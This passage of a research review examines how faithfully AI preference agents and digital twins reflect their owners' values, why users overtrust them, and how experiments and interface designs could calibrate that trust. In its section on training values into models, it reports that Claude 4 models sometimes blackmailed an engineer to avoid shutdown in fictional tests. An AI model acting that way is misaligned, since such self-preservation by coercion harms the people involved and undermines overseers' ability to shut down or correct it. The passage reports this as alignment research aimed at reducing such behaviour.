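| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
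| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A normalised score of 0.75 sounds respectable, but here an agent could earn it without knowing anything about anyone.

The self-written paragraph is the closest of these to the custom instructions that chatbot users write, and it produced almost no improvement. Custom instructions may work better than this result suggests, because participants wrote about their background and personality, whereas someone instructing an assistant can write about the decisions it will face.

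The interview did help, by 9 points over demographics. A random fifth of the transcript was enough for most of that gain, bringing the agent to 67.1 percent. The other four-fifths, roughly an hour and a half of talking, added 2.3 points. If people grow more attached to an agent the longer they work on it, their confidence could keep rising long after its fidelity has levelled off.

The transcripts also give a rough value of one half for $q$, the share of decisions that a person's input bears on. They contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. If the whole gain came from that half of the questions, it was about 18 points there and zero on the rest.

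The results for the games were less encouraging. In one game, people decide how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents that knew only demographics were off by 0.27 on average in predicting people's choices, and agents with both the interview and the survey were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The man's line about giving to family expresses a value of this kind, and he wrote it with no money at stake.

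### Other tests of digital twins

Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for testing "digital twins", which are AI models of particular people. It covers 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from this dataset have an accuracy of about 0.72 raw and 0.88 normalised, close to Park and colleagues' results.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found much less benefit from knowing people in detail. Across a wide range of outcomes, twins with full profiles scored 0.748 and those with only demographics scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. Even random answers scored 0.629, because the measure gives credit for near misses. Demographics alone therefore gave the twins almost all of their advantage over random answers.

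Part of the disagreement may come from the models, since Park and colleagues used one released about a year later. Another likely reason is how much the new questions differed from the old ones. Survey answers helped Park and colleagues' agents most on questions about attitudes, where the model could predict one attitude from others. Extra information didn't help the same agents predict choices in games, which matches the finding in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*.

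A profile can also contain the right information but have too little effect. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) compared giving a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, a person's whole survey with giving it only the evidence that a program had learned to select for each kind of question. Selection raised exact matches from 57.3 to 62.3 percent in one round of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 percent in another, with no extra work from the people surveyed. A developer could therefore improve an agent's fidelity without its owner noticing, and an owner who keeps adding lines to a profile may be making the useful ones less effective.

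The best survey result so far is 75.2 percent, which Park and colleagues reached by training a smaller model on interviews, surveys and other participants' answers to the same questions it would face. An ordinary preference agent won't have those answers. At the end of 2026, an agent built from a long interview and a survey agrees with its owner on a little under three-quarters of attitude questions, and there is no good evidence that it predicts costly choices better than guessing the average choice would.

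### When everyone's agent gives the same answer

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many of the models stayed close to the population average or to their own built-in expectations, so the paper concludes that low average error does not show that a model is imitating a particular person. Researchers use the term "homogenisation" for the wider tendency of agents built for different people to give similar answers.

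To see how it can be mistaken for fidelity, suppose an agent faces 100 questions. Nine in ten people give the same answer on 80 of them, and people are evenly divided on the other 20.

| | 80 popular questions | 20 divisive questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that ignores its profile | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Agent that uses its profile | 90% | 80% | 88% |

The profile adds 30 points on the fifth of questions that divide people, but only 6 points overall. An owner who tries three random questions has about an even chance of seeing no divisive ones ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), in which case they learn nothing from the trial about whether the profile works.

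Park and colleagues checked for this by also running the model with no information about the person. Agents given only demographics agreed with this generic version 75 percent of the time and with their own person 61 percent. Agents given the interview and survey agreed with the generic version 64 percent of the time and with their own person 73 percent. The extra information also made the agents differ more from one another, raising the spread of their answers from 70 to 87 percent of the spread among real people.

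Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 invented people to play, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies. One of their measures is the number of answer options that a population effectively uses on a question:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the population choosing option $c$. With five options, $E$ is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if the answers are spread evenly. On a personality questionnaire, real people averaged 3.69, and all but one of the models scored lower. On 131 moral dilemmas, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 1.20, which is about the value if 91 percent of the characters chose one answer and the rest chose another. On 17 of the dilemmas, all 1,144 characters gave the same answer.

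No real people answered the dilemmas, so some of that agreement may be realistic. Other models gave much more varied answers, but a character's ideology explained at most half a percent of the variation in any model's moral answers. Disagreement between two agents therefore doesn't show that either is following its profile.

The models that followed their characters' personality traits most closely erred in a different way, by exaggerating them. Characters described as high and low on a trait differed by more than 6 standard deviations, and in one model by 13.7. Xiao and colleagues compared this with ordinary differences between groups of people, where 2 would be huge. That comparison is a bit unfair, because the characters were high or low on the trait by design. If real people's scores on a trait followed a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4 on the same measure.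 But 6 is still an exaggeration, similar to when an agent in Fell's study turned one opinion about tariffs into a rule.

These were mostly small models playing invented people. The evidence about larger models is mostly about creative writing, and it is weaker than its reputation. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent, but the answers also included sculptors, pickpockets and many rarer images. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

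They also object to the cut-off for calling two answers similar. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas were above it. The original pairs exceeded it two or three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Even so, 80 percent is a high share of answers to be about rivers. The more useful finding for preference agents is that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a model's favourite answer is not fixed.

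Sometimes the owner has not specified anything relevant. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents showed only weak individual preferences about what to read. One suggested reason is that many of them run on the same models. Another is that their owners' set-up files don't have to mention reading preferences, so the agents may not have had their owners' tastes to follow.

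### Values put in by training

When a developer trains values into a model, new cases can differ from the training examples in the type of task as well as the subject. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional tests. In one test, an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which the model couldn't take actions such as sending an email. Kutasov and colleagues think that where training examples are thin, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

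To fix this, they first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like the tests, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1 percent. But training on near copies of the tests did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits of other situations. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have gained confidence for much the same reason as a person who keeps correcting a profile and retrying the same question.

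Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas carried over to new cases much better, even though the model never faced the dilemmas itself in these examples. It matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth as much text and also improved the audit scores. Training on both documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training.

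The written explanation also affects what a model learns from examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical examples can learn different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications. This is some encouragement for people who help to write rules, but less for people who only rate answers, because the same ratings could support several sets of values.

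Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show that some methods generalise better than others. Those results concern conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as blackmail. A contested value such as impartiality may be harder to carry into new situations because people disagree about what it requires there. Collective Constitutional AI, which used publicly chosen rules, didn't settle whether contested values are harder to carry over.

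### Scoring behaviour against a written set of values

Researchers can test whether a model follows written values in new cases by having other models compare its answers with those values. In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), several models answer everyday questions from the internet forum Reddit without being shown the values or told that their answers will be judged. A judge model then reads the values and two unlabelled answers and picks the answer that fits better. It judges each pair in both orders, and if it picks a different answer when the order changes, the researchers count the pair as a tie.

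Every model takes turns as judge, and the verdicts of models that score well count for more. If $T_{ij}$ is the share of judge $i$'s support that goes to model $j$, the final scores $t$ satisfy

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}$$

Suppose model A gives 60 percent of its support to itself and 40 percent to model B, while B gives 80 percent to A and 20 percent to itself. A simple average would give A 70 percent. The weighted score gives A two-thirds, because the higher-scoring model's judgements count for more and A rated itself lower than B did. The weighting assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the values better also judges them better. Chang and colleagues admit that this may hold for kindness but not for plain speaking.

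The same study also used its method to measure how far a prompt can change a model. It gave each of five models five personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a neutral one, and scored all 25 combinations. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21 percent. A short instruction can therefore outweigh the choice of model, but the shares depend on how different the personas are. A utilitarian and a Taoist differ more than two neighbours who both value family and independence, so with ordinary people's profiles the model would probably account for a larger share.

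A user could replace the researchers' values with their own and find out which model fits them best. But the result would only rank the models, so the user still wouldn't know how many of their next hundred decisions the top-ranked model would get right. The judges would also be applying the models' reading of "gives readily to family" rather than the user's.

### How much more confidence is justified

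Park and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how much more confidence people should have in an agent after describing themselves to it. On questions about attitudes, a long interview justifies about 9 points more confidence than demographics alone, and an interview with a survey justifies about 12. A paragraph about oneself justifies no measurable increase, and none of the three does when the agent has to predict what the person will do with real money. A participant whose confidence rose by 25 points after an interview would have raised it far more than these figures justify. But nobody in that study saw or corrected their agent, so the figures don't include any accuracy gained from corrections, or lost when the model applies them too widely.

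How much confidence is justified also varies from person to person. A profile adds little for someone whose opinions are mostly popular, because the model's default already matches them. Someone with unusual opinions has more to gain, but only if the model departs from its default when the profile calls for it, and several of these tests found that models mostly didn't. People with unusual opinions should therefore start with less confidence than the published averages suggest, and raise it only after seeing the agent decide as they would in some cases where most people would choose differently.

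The man's correction gives him reason to expect better replies to charities and to his nephew. But the correction says almost nothing about guests, so he should trust the assistant with his mother's visit about as much as he would if it had no profile.

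## Designs that win acceptance without misleading people about accuracy

A developer would have to test the assistant's replies about both money and guests before telling the man that his correction improved only the replies about money. Finding out whether correcting a profile makes people overconfident requires a different kind of study, one that compares people who corrected their profiles with people who corrected nothing.

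### An experiment with three groups

Suppose researchers recruit people who want an agent to answer routine messages. Everyone fills in the same questionnaire, and a language model drafts a profile of each person. The researchers randomly assign people to three groups. The real-participation group spends half an hour correcting their profiles, and the researchers build the agents from the corrected versions. The discarded-input group does the same, but the researchers secretly build its agents from the original drafts. The comparison group reads the drafts, spends the rest of the half-hour on an unrelated task, and also gets agents built from the drafts. Everyone then watches their agent answer three trial questions, with no chance to revise anything.

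The agents of the discarded-input group and the comparison group have equal fidelity on average, because neither group's agents use any corrections. If the discarded-input group expects more agreement than the comparison group, the whole difference is inflation. The real-participation and discarded-input groups did the same work, so any difference between them comes from their agents. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of comparison as the typical test of whether trust is appropriate, in which researchers vary how trustworthy a system is and see whether people's reliance on it changes.

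The researchers should not try to equalise fidelity afterwards by selecting participants whose corrected agents scored no better than the uncorrected ones. Those participants may have had less to correct or been worse at explaining themselves, and either could affect their confidence.

Right after the trial questions, participants rate how fair the procedure was. They then decide 20 held-out scenarios themselves and, before seeing the agent's decisions, predict how many match their own, with a bonus for accuracy. To measure willingness to delegate, the researchers could borrow a method from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which people bid for the chance to use an AI tool that would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. In this study, participants would bid to have the agent decide a new scenario, and earn 50 cents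 if its decision matched the one they had already recorded for it. Someone who expects a match 70 percent of the time should bid about 35 cents. A higher bid suggests that they like the agent for reasons other than how often they expect it to match them, or that they enjoy gambling.

The closest existing model for such a design is the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), with 267 American adults. Participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar lotteries. They also decided whether the AI should work from their instructions or from their past choices. They then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI, so they had no reason to choose more consistently than usual. The AI matched 71 percent of the new choices when it worked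 from the instructions and 74 percent when it worked from past choices.

Participants mostly delegated to the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the agent that did better, which could be the result of guessing. This figure may slightly understate their judgment, because with only 13 questions, one lucky match moves a score by almost 8 points, so the "better" agent was sometimes only the luckier one. Everyone supplied both kinds of information, so the experiment can't show whether supplying information raised confidence.

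A three-group experiment would have to be fairly large. If the gap between predicted and actual agreement varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting 5 points of inflation, or about 100 in each group to detect 10 points.

### What each view predicts

| | Unearned confidence | Good grounds for confidence | Little effect, or more criticism |
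|---|---|---|---|
| Real participation, compared with none | Predicted agreement rises more than actual agreement | Both rise by about the same amount | Predicted agreement stays level or falls, even if actual agreement rises |
| Discarded input, compared with none | Predicted agreement rises | Little or no rise, because people notice that the agent hasn't improved | No rise, or a fall |
| Willingness to delegate | Rises in both groups that made corrections | Rises only where the agent improved | Unchanged or lower |

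All three views are compatible with higher fairness ratings in both groups that made corrections, since nobody yet knows that the researchers discarded some of the input. If fairness ratings rise and predicted agreement doesn't, participation has increased acceptance of the AI without inflating expectations of its accuracy.

Those who think participation gives good grounds for confidence could object that the discarded-input group was lied to. A sensible person who believes an agent contains their corrections will expect it to be better, and three trial questions may not change their mind. The researchers should therefore tell half of this group the truth just before they make their predictions. If those people predict no more agreement than the comparison group, the others' extra confidence was a reasonable inference from a false statement. If they still predict more, something besides information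 is raising their confidence. They might also predict less because they are annoyed at having been lied to.

The evidence is tentative and mixed. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, suggests that a language model can gain trust by refining its plan even when its planning ability has not improved. But in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated errands, such as booking a flight, and those who could edit the agent's plan were less confident in it than those who couldn't. Their lower confidence was justified, because editing made the plans slightly worse on average, mainly by spoiling good ones. However, the errands came with instructions, so people weren't telling the agent anything about their own values.

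### Debriefing people who were deceived

Before participants leave and before any agent acts for its owner, the researchers should tell the discarded-input group that they threw away its corrections, and why. They should then offer to rebuild each agent with the corrections or delete it. Participants should be able to withdraw their data, and nobody should lose a bonus because the researchers gave them a worse agent. The comparison group should also get a chance to correct its profiles.

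Debriefing may not fully undo the deception. Strandberg and colleagues found that false feedback about people's own answers could change their attitudes well beyond the experiment. The researchers could ask people again, after the debriefing and a few weeks later, how much they would trust the agent that ignored their corrections.

Researchers could also run an experiment without deception by telling everyone who makes corrections that a coin toss will decide whether the agent uses them, and revealing the result at the end. This would probably weaken any effect, since people would know their corrections might not be used.

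### Sealed answers and blind comparisons

Designers can work on preventing overtrust before this experiment is run, because users need to know how good an agent is whatever the source of their confidence. A better test than Fell's, which let people revise the profile and try again, uses new scenarios and sealed answers. The person decides each case, the agent decides it once, and nobody edits the profile in between. If the person edits the profile after a failure, the next test needs new scenarios.

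Answering first should also make people less likely to go along with the AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that techniques such as withholding an AI's recommendation until people commit to a judgement reduce undue deference more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people in which three techniques of this general kind failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

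People can still abandon a good answer after seeing an AI's advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities, then saw a language model's advice, which was bad half the time. On the logic questions, people who saw the advice in its ordinary form switched to wrong advice 56 percent of the time when it differed from their own answer. An agent's score should therefore depend on the sealed answer, which the person gives before seeing the agent's decision. The software can record later changes separately, since some will be improvements.

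A blind comparison can show whether an agent reflects its owner's values or just gives popular answers, which a sealed test can't do. The developer runs a generic agent, with no profile, on the same scenarios and shows the person both agents' answers without labels. The developer could also use an agent built for someone else, which is a harder test because its answers won't stand out as bland. The software should remove personal details and rewrite all the answers in one style, or people may recognise their own phrases and mistake them for their own judgement. If someone can't tell which answers came from their agent, the profile made little visible difference in those cases.

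Generic agents can do almost as well as personalized ones. In Peng, Gui and colleagues' *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a model given no information about individuals scored 0.734, compared with 0.748 for digital twins with full profiles. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent with no information about the person matched 65 percent of choices, so people whose instructions produced an agent that matched 71 percent had improved it by only 6 percentage points.

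### What 20 scenarios can show

Suppose a woman corrects her agent's profile and predicts that it will agree with her 85 percent of the time. On 20 held-out scenarios, it matches 12 of her sealed answers, or 60 percent, and a generic agent matches 11.

$$\text{gap} = 85\% - \frac{12}{20} = 25 \text{ points} \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{12}{20} - \frac{11}{20} = 5 \text{ points}$$

The gap suggests that she overtrusts her agent, but only a comparison group could show how much of the gap is inflation. The 5-point gain comes from a single scenario. If these were yes-or-no questions and the two agents disagreed on five of them, hers was right on three and the generic one on two, the closest possible split.

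Her agent's true fidelity is also uncertain. If $X$ is the number of matches in 20, the ends of the 95 percent interval are the values $p_L$ and $p_U$ for which

$$P(X \ge 12 \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le 12 \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

They come to about 36 and 81 percent, so the agent could be worse than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions or right about four times in five.

The test is still useful because it can expose a large mistake. An agent with 85 percent fidelity would match 12 or fewer of 20 answers only about 0.6 percent of the time, so her prediction was almost certainly too high. But a short test is too little evidence that an agent is good. Even 18 matches out of 20 would leave the lower end of the interval at about 68 percent. To measure a fidelity of 60 percent to within 5 points, she would have to decide about 370 scenarios, more than six hours' work at one a minute. She might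 also answer some scenarios differently a second time, so 85 percent may be more than any agent could achieve.

Pooling results across users makes the average much more precise. If 200 people each decide 20 scenarios and the true fidelity of their agents has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average will be accurate to within about 2.5 points. They should get different scenarios, because results from the same 20 would reveal little about any others.

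The woman can also combine her own result with everyone else's. Suppose other people's agents average 70 percent, with the same standard deviation of 15 points ($\tau$), and her own score of 60 percent has a standard error of 11 points ($s$). A reasonable estimate gives more weight to whichever figure is less uncertain:

$$\frac{\tau^2 \times 60 + s^2 \times 70}{\tau^2 + s^2} = \frac{225 \times 60 + 121 \times 70}{346} \approx 63.5\%$$

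Pooling can hide large differences. An average of 60 percent could mean that every agent has 60 percent fidelity, that half have 80 and half have 40, or that agents do well on money and badly on family. Combining her result with the average will overstate her agent's fidelity if her opinions are unusual, since agents tend to do worst for people like her. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, agents did better on average with past choices than with written instructions, but the instructions worked better for 28 percent of people, in some cases through luck. A developer that publishes an average should therefore also publish the spread, and separate results for each subject and for people with unusual opinions.

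### Showing failures and untested areas

Fell proposes being more open about how far an agent's abilities generalise. For the man with the email assistant, this could be a page that lists 17 matches out of 20 on money, 9 out of 20 on requests for his time, and no tests on house guests, with the failures written out in full. The page is meant to stop him assuming that if an agent does well on one subject, it will do well on another.

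A general warning may not be enough. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a fixed warning that appeared whenever the system detected a problem had almost no observable effect, and people didn't revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system got worse. The study did not randomize when to intervene, so this is weak evidence about cause. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a reminder to check the advice did help with logic questions. People followed good advice 1.17 times as often as bad advice without the reminder, and 1.62 times as often with it. The reminder brought no clear improvement on estimation questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, which understates the result for logic questions.

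The evidence for showing people examples of failure is also mixed. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's predictions about 15 pictures of skin lesions. Beforehand, some people saw examples of confident or unsure predictions, and one group also saw that rotating or blurring a picture could change the AI's prediction. Only that group differed reliably from people who saw no examples, and only in their ratings of individual cases. People did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases.

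Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and measures of the AI's accuracy, and the briefing explained about 3 percent more. But most people's trust ratings were around 70 percent, so the gap depended heavily on how accurate the AI was in the set they saw. For the ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation and the briefing explained another 5.4 percent. A developer therefore has reason to choose representative examples and to keep explaining them.

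Contradictions may be easier for users to act on. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A developer could give the agent the same scenario in five slightly different wordings and show the user when its decisions differ. This would not reveal an agent that is consistently wrong.

### Showing what the profile changed

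The software could expose a leaning that agents share, like the one towards slower car charging in Fell's study, by showing beside each decision how many other users' agents decided the same way and how many of the users themselves did. If 95 percent of agents support a proposal and only 55 percent of people do, a user has reason to suspect that their agent's support comes from the model rather than from the profile. People should see these figures only after locking in their own answer, or they may follow the majority. The evidence for this idea is indirect. For example, one student did not notice an image generator's poor pictures of one nationality until seeing them beside its pictures of another.

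A related design shows people which decisions each line of their profile changed, so that they don't credit their instructions with something the model would have done anyway. The software runs the agent with and without each line and lists the decisions that differ. The man might learn that "gives readily to family" changed 3 decisions out of 20, all about money. This takes no effort from him, but a profile of 30 lines needs at least 600 extra runs for 20 scenarios. If two lines have similar meanings, both can seem useless because removing either one alone may change nothing. Fell also expects it to be hard to establish which details influence an agent most, and thinks the answer will vary between models.

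The wording of such a report matters because an agent that adds "because you told me you give readily to family" may sound more convincing whether or not it is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a similar problem with citations. Doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34 percent when it didn't. But doctors who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 92 percent when it didn't. The doctors judged whether a citation supported the advice, so those who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to say that it did. Still, it would be safer to tell the man "this reply would have been the same without your profile" than to quote his profile back to him.

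### Limiting what the agent may do

Fell also suggests restricting an agent to areas where it has demonstrated good alignment, or letting the user decide whether to restrict it. Unlike a warning, a restriction works even if the user ignores it. The man's assistant could answer charities by itself, draft replies to requests for his time, and leave his sister's email alone. Many people seem to want something like this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that adults asked about 45 situations from everyday life and work preferred to let AI do much of a task while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

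Deciding where a tested area ends is difficult. A request for a loan to cover their mother's care involves money, family and the man's time, but the assistant may classify it as an ordinary money question. Testing each area separately also means answering 20 or more scenarios per area, and 20 scenarios still leave uncertainty about the result.

Asking for approval also has drawbacks. In He and colleagues' study, letting people step in while the agent carried out a plan raised success on one errand from 6 to 23 percent, because they could stop it choosing the wrong itinerary. But this took more effort and didn't make people's trust more accurate overall. Limits on an agent's autonomy could even make people too comfortable. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), people trusted an agent less when it personalised its behaviour without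 regard to their privacy preferences, but this effect was weaker when the agent's autonomy depended on the risk, even though the agent still ignored their preferences.

Fell also proposes presenting the agent as a well-acquainted adviser rather than a copy of the user. If the agent says "I suggest saying yes", the user may ask whether the suggestion is right, rather than just whether it sounds familiar, as they may when told "you would say yes". Fell's participants wanted to start with an adviser anyway. But they also wanted to spend less time on energy decisions, and Fell expects people to accept some bad advice because they won't examine it.

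It is hard to make people examine an AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The people who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but they did significantly better only than those who considered changes. After statistical adjustment for individual differences, they seemed to do worse than people who did neither. Participants thought the questions about changes were more helpful, so developers can't rely on users' opinions to pick the design that works.

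### Whether candour costs acceptance

A developer might object that nobody will accept an agent after reading a list of its failures, and there is some evidence for this. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten demonstrations of an AI tool that drew diagrams. The average bid to use it was 27 cents when it failed once, 24 cents when it failed three times and 21 cents when it failed five times. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting the uncertain words in a model's advice made people think the advice was less accurate and less helpful. When people were making estimates, hiding the model's final answer so that they had to work it out from the explanation nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which designs that encouraged people to deliberate reduced overreliance but got worse ratings from users.

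Lower bids are a loss for the developer but not necessarily for the user, since a tool that succeeds half the time is worth less than one that succeeds nine times in ten. If the demonstrations were a fair guide, a 50-cent reward would be worth 45 cents on average with the better tool and 25 cents with the worse one. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids dropped by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough because people may have been allowing for their own skill at writing instructions, but it gives little sign that they overreacted to seeing failures.

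Other evidence suggests that people can know about a system's failures and still want to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants knew how large the forecasting model's errors were, and most still chose it if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study, found that even serious errors made little difference to how much people used AI if they felt it helped them do more. One woman's chatbot repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before a meeting with investors. She still thought it had brought her closer to her potential. People who had given up on AI after a bad experience were probably less likely to be in such a study.

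People may accept candour more easily when they can act on what they learn. Participants who tried a more transparent recommender system in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) said that transparency alone was not enough to build trust, and four of them valued it more when it came with control. *Exploring the Role of Interaction Data to Empower End-User Decision-Making* (2026) notes earlier research in which learning about data collection made people more distrustful, but argues that software can show users how it uses their data without losing their trust. For a preference agent, each failure on the list could come with a way to correct the profile or stop the agent from acting on that subject.

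The three-group experiment could test this. After making their first predictions, a randomly chosen half of each group would see their agent's failures and untested areas. They would then predict its agreement on new scenarios, rate the procedure's fairness again, and bid to have it act for them. If disclosure works as intended, predictions will move closer to the agent's actual agreement, bids will fall most where the agent does badly, and fairness ratings will hold steady. If fairness ratings also fall sharply, the objection is right that buy-in depended on people not knowing how often the agent was wrong.
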